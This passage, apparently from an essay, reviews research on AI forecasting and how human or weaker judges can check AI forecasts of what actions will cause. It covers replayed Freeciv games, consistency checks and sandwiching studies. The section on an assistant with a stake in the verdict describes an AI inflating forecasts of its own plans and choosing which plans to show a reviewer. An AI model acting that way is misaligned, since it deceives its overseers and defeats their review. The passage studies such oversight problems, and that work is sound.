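De Neufville values human judgment less than he once did. He now thinks people often rely on judgment because full analysis would take too long. An AI doesn't need that shortcut, because it can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. The system has faults, including overconfidence and trouble reading some web pages, but he expects developers to fix many of them and notes that people share several of the others. He is still unsure how much human supervision AI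 forecasters need. He works with Preseen, so his interest in the answer is opposite to Good Judgment's.

In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) goes further and treats the matter as settled for ordinary questions about whether an event will happen. He writes that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people, and that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialised ones. A team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, so on this view few users would pay for human help even if it could still improve the AI's forecast slightly. He does not extend the claim to forecasts of what would happen if somebody took a particular action.

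An earlier Astral Codex Ten post, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, relies partly on trading profits as evidence. It reports a startup founder's claim that an AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. Founders whose systems lost money have less reason to share their results. Large profits would also show only that an AI had beaten the traders who bet against it, not whether a skilled person could have made it more accurate.

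People and AI can also make the same mistakes. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous math problems, that year. AI has since solved one. Events with a 5% chance sometimes happen, but Alexander says both kinds of forecaster have underestimated AI progress every year. A person reviewing the AI's forecast on questions like these would have found little to object to.

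Harford gives a reason for people to keep forecasting even if they don't make forecasts more accurate. Much of the value of planning for possible futures comes from experts and decision-makers thinking them through together, and someone who only asks an AI for the answer misses this, like a student who has an AI write an essay. If the director works out her own forecast of the complaints, she learns which assumptions the plan depends on, such as passengers finding the new stops easily. If one of those assumptions proves wrong after the stops move, she is more likely to notice than if she had only read that the plan had a 70% chance of success.

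## How far forecasting questions stand in for judging an AI's actions

Wilson's results suggest that AI systems now forecast about as well as professionals on ordinary tournament questions. Those questions are about what will happen, and doing well on them doesn't guarantee that a system can predict what an action will change. The bus director needs that second kind of prediction to decide whether to approve the plan.

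### Conditional and causal forecasts

A conditional forecast gives the chance of one event assuming another happens, while a causal forecast gives the chance of that event if somebody makes the other happen. The two can differ greatly, because a forecaster who learns that something happened also learns about the circumstances that led to it.

FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* gives an example. The company, which sells AI forecasts, asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 how likely AI was to cause an event with more than $1 billion in damage. Its forecast was 62% if the US passed a law before the end of 2026 to pause the training of the most advanced AI, and 8% if it didn't. If these were forecasts of the law's effect, they would mean that the law makes such an event almost eight times as likely. But the model's explanation was that the law had only a 1.5% chance of passing, and that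 Congress would probably pass it only after some shock, which could also cause the damage. The forecasts may be sensible answers to the question, but they would mislead a legislator deciding how to vote.

The director has a similar problem, because her own approval is evidence about the plan. Suppose the plan is equally likely to be sound or flawed. A sound plan has an 80% chance of shortening journeys and a flawed one has a 20% chance. She approves 90% of sound plans and 30% of flawed ones. If the city carried out the plan regardless of her decision, the chance of shorter journeys would be 50%. But three-quarters of the plans she approves are sound, so the chance of shorter journeys given her approval is 65%. If she asks for that conditional forecast before reviewing the plan and approves the plan because the answer is 65%, she is relying on a review she hasn't done.

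FutureSearch tries to get causal answers by limiting itself to decisions that meet four conditions: one person is deciding, that person supplies the background, the decision will be made soon, and it is hard to reverse. The company then tells its AI to imagine advising that person and to forecast each option separately, allowing for other people's reactions. It considers the results as good as a great human forecaster's advice, but it bases this on the AI's reasoning, not on scored outcomes. The director's plan meets the first three conditions but not the fourth, because she could move the stops back.

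Alexander also describes forecasting the outcome under many combinations of background circumstances and comparing cases that differ only in the action. Ten yes-or-no circumstances produce 1,024 combinations, which are far too many for a person to forecast but easy for an AI. The comparison will still mislead if it leaves out something that affects both the action and the outcome. No study has measured how well this approach works.

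Alexander also reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested models in about late 2025 and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because they did not fully understand the concept. The experts he spoke to in November 2026 thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions. They would not guess how it compared with the average smart person, but expected better measurements within a few months.

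When forecasters predict what will happen under each of two conditions, real events can test only the predictions for the condition that occurs. *Some Thoughts on Conditional Forecasts* gives an example from the 2020 US election. The grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy commissioned forecasts of five indicators, including GDP and total COVID deaths, for a Trump win and for a Trump loss. Trump lost, so nobody can score the forecasts for a win, and the scores for a loss can't show what difference the result made.

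### Replaying a game to see what would have happened

The Forecasting Research Institute avoids this problem by using Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game Civilization in which rival nations build cities, discover technologies and fight. Researchers can save a game, then play on from that point with and without a single change.

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) tried this in June with two changes, switching a nation's government to a republic and adding 500 gold to its treasury. Forecasters read a report on the game at turn 60 and predicted its later state. The models' forecasts responded to the changes. In a control test with one model, conditional wording without a real change barely affected the score (0.165, compared with 0.169). The paper presents these trials as demonstrations, not as a full test of causal forecasting.

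In a larger study with the same name, published in November, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) replayed each of eight saved games 1,000 times, with chance events varying each time. If a nation loses a city in 300 of the replays, the true chance of that loss is about 30%. The researchers could therefore score a forecast by its squared distance from the true chance, which removes the luck of a single outcome.

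Researchers asked 24 models about an event, told them something that happened after turn 60, and asked again. The correct answer was the event's frequency among the replays in which that fact was true. On average, the models' second forecasts were no more accurate than their first. When the fact changed the true chance by more than five percentage points, the models changed their forecasts in the right direction about nine times in ten, but often by the wrong amount.

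This result doesn't show that conditional questions are harder than ordinary ones, since the models' average error was 0.119 after they were given the fact and 0.141 on a separate set of ordinary questions. On both sets, every model did worse than a baseline that used the frequency of similar events in other games, so the models seem to have understood the game poorly. The researchers also ran most models at their lowest reasoning setting, so the results may understate what the models can do.

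For causal questions, the November study used a simulated epidemic instead of Freeciv. Models forecast how many new infections there would be in a population of 5,000 if 25%, 50% or 90% of people received a vaccine. All 23 models that answered every question did better than a baseline that ignored the vaccine. But on forecasts without vaccination, only 7 of 24 models beat a standard set of epidemic equations that used only the information in the report.

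Randomised experiments let researchers score causal forecasts in the real world, because the control group shows what happens without the action. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the published plans of economics studies, nearly all randomised, and compared their forecasts with results released later. On 862 effects from 21 papers, GPT-6 Astra had a mean squared error of 0.021, with effects measured in standard deviations of each outcome. Always predicting no effect would have given an error of 0.040, and predicting the average effect from the other papers would have given 0.035.

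Current models can therefore forecast some causal effects much better than a simple guess. But Vivalt did not ask people to forecast the same effects, so the results don't measure a prediction gap. The results also concern average effects in carefully described trials. Forecasts tended to be more accurate when study plans were longer, and an AI's one-off proposal may come with much less information.

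### Consequences that arrive late or never

Tournament questions usually resolve within months, but moving bus stops could affect where people choose to live for decades afterward. If the director rejects the plan, she will never observe its effects.

Good short-range forecasts may also be a poor guide to long-range ones. In the Freeciv study, Lee and colleagues asked models for a number that the outcome had only a 25% chance of exceeding. For forecasts 150 turns ahead, outcomes exceeded it 56% of the time. The models also set the number too low for historical US measles cases, where outcomes 20 weeks ahead exceeded it 82% of the time.

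*Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) found that more capable models made worse forecasts of series with accelerating growth and a risk of sudden change, including simulated epidemics. The later study found the opposite in its own epidemic model, so the pattern depends on the task. A judge still can't assume that the model with the best general record will be best at forecasting the rare, fast-moving events that matter most.

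Some forecasts will take decades to test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the median forecast from four leading models was a 6% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. Human experts gave 2% on a similar question. If no such catastrophe happens, the 6% forecast will have a Brier score of 0.0036 and the 2% forecast a score of 0.0004. Even after 24 years, that difference would give almost no evidence about which forecast was better.

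### Checking whether forecasts fit together

A judge who can't wait for outcomes can test whether a forecaster's probabilities are consistent. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed this for AI systems that outperform people. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it should give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If it doesn't, at least one forecast is wrong, though the check can't show which.

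Even a weak judge can catch a strong system's errors by checking whether its answers are consistent. If a chess position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change who should win. Leela, an engine that plays far better than any person, sometimes gave drastically different winning chances after such a change, though in fewer than one position in a thousand.

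For example, Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked for the chance that a share's return the next day would fall in various ranges, measured in standard deviations.

| Range of the return | Stated probability |
|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | 40.00% |
| 0 to 1 | 38.33% |
| −1 to 1 | 81.67% |

The third range consists of the other two, so its probability should be 78.33%. Someone who could bet at these odds would buy two tickets for a total of $78.33, one for each narrow range, with each paying $100 if the return fell in its range. They would also sell a $100 ticket on the wide range for $81.67. If the return fell in the wide range, the bettor would collect $100 and pay out $100. Otherwise no ticket would pay. Either way, the bettor would keep $3.34. This guaranteed profit is called a Dutch book, and its size measures the inconsistency.

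Fluri and colleagues tested GPT-4 on several kinds of consistency check. They also tried telling it to work out the opposite of each question and answer the two together. The table shows how often its answers were badly inconsistent.

| Check | GPT-4 | GPT-4 told to consider the opposite question |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the answer | 12.5% | 17.3% |
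| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 58.8% | 68.6% |

The instruction largely fixed the problem it addressed, but it didn't make GPT-4 more consistent in general. The high failure rate on the Bayes' rule check matters most for judging actions, because that check involves conditional forecasts.

Consistency is also related to accuracy, but not reliably enough to replace it. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) ran ten checks on a range of models and compared the results with Brier scores. On questions from forecasting platforms, the check that stood out tests whether the chance of one event, multiplied by the chance of a second event given the first, equals the stated chance of both. Inconsistency on this check had a correlation of 0.92 with forecasting error. Other checks were nearly useless for predicting accuracy. On questions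 written from news articles, models that did better on the check of whether the chances of an event happening and not happening add up to 100% tended to forecast slightly worse.

Paleka and colleagues then adjusted a model's forecasts to pass particular checks. The forecasts became more consistent on those checks, but not reliably more accurate. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question would pass several of the checks, and the researchers warn that a model trained for consistency could learn to pass without forecasting any better.

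Andrews and Sarkar's newer work on 15 models supports the same conclusion. The more consistent models were generally more accurate, but accuracy varied much less than consistency. Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, while the least consistent model was about a hundred times worse than the most consistent by the betting measure. Adding irrelevant details to a question could make a model's answers ten times less consistent.

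Consistent forecasts can still all be wrong. If the bus system's AI always overestimates how quickly passengers adapt, its forecasts of complaints after one, two and three months may be consistent with each other but far too optimistic. A dishonest AI could give the same forecasts. Fluri and colleagues add that their consistency checks don't suit forecasts that affect what happens. For example, if an unfavorable forecast leads the director to reject the plan, the predicted outcome won't happen.

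### An assistant with a stake in the verdict

In most forecasting experiments, the assistant has nothing to gain from the person's final answer. But an AI that learns from the director's grades gets higher grades when she expects its plan to succeed, so a good record on tournament questions doesn't show that its forecasts of its own plans are honest.

If the director consults the system that wrote the plan, it will have detailed information about the plan but also an incentive to favour it. Its forecast may also repeat any mistake that led it to propose the plan. A copy of the system may not benefit from this particular grade, but it will tend to make the same mistakes, and training may have given it the same tendency to promote its own plans.

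A weaker model from another developer is more independent but less accurate. Suppose the strong system's honest forecasts are typically off by 5 percentage points and the weaker model's by 15, with unrelated errors. The two will typically differ by about 16 points even when both are honest, so if the strong system inflates one forecast by 20 points, the larger gap could easily be due to chance. But if it inflates its forecasts for 25 plans by that much, they will average about 20 points higher than the weaker model's, with a standard error of only 3. The weaker model can therefore expose a steady bias over many forecasts that it could not expose in one, unless it shares that bias.

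The AI also chooses which plans the director sees. Suppose ten plans are equally good, and the director typically misjudges each by 10 points in either direction. If the AI submits the one that looks best to her, she will overrate it by about 15 points on average. Her record on tournament questions would not reveal this error, because the people who write those questions aren't trying to exploit her mistakes.

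### Tests with known answers

Researchers have mostly studied weaker judges on questions that already have answers. *A Comparative Analysis on Ethical Benchmarking in Large Language Models* (2024) explains that one design is called sandwiching because the AI's ability lies between that of ordinary people and experts. Ordinary people try to get correct answers with the AI's help, and researchers use expert knowledge to check whether they succeeded.

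Bowman and colleagues used this design in their 2022 experiment, where people with an unreliable chatbot did better than either the chatbot alone or unaided people. The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects, and a time-limited version of QuALITY, a reading test on long passages. Participants only chatted with the model, a method the researchers called a trivial baseline for more elaborate methods of oversight.

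Later work was less encouraging. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, strong models with weak supervisors showed only part of their ability. In the two studies with a highly accurate model, elaborate assistance had no overall advantage over simply consulting the model.

Sandwiching needs experts who know more than the AI, and such experts are becoming hard to find in forecasting. Forecasting questions can be scored without them, because the answer becomes known when the event happens or fails to happen. Until then nobody knows it, including the AI. But an outcome is less informative than an expert's answer, because an expert can point out the false step in an argument. Judged by the outcome alone, a sound forecast of 70% will look wrong three times in ten.

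Replayable games could combine some advantages of both designs. Questions about real events resolve only once, so it can take dozens of them to show that an assistant forecasts better than a person. With 1,000 replays of a game, a single question would be enough to show which forecast was closer to the true chance. Experimenters could also plant advice they knew was wrong, which they can't do with real future events.

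In such an experiment, an AI might propose that a nation become a republic, and people would grade the proposal with help from the same AI, a copy or a weaker model. Replaying the game with and without the change would then show how good the proposal was. No published experiment seems to have done this. In the June pilot, which did not test an assistant, ten people answered 24 questions about Freeciv, and their average forecast was about as accurate as giving every possible answer equal probability. Participants would therefore need to learn the game first, and real-world knowledge, such as the director's knowledge of the new school, would be of little use.
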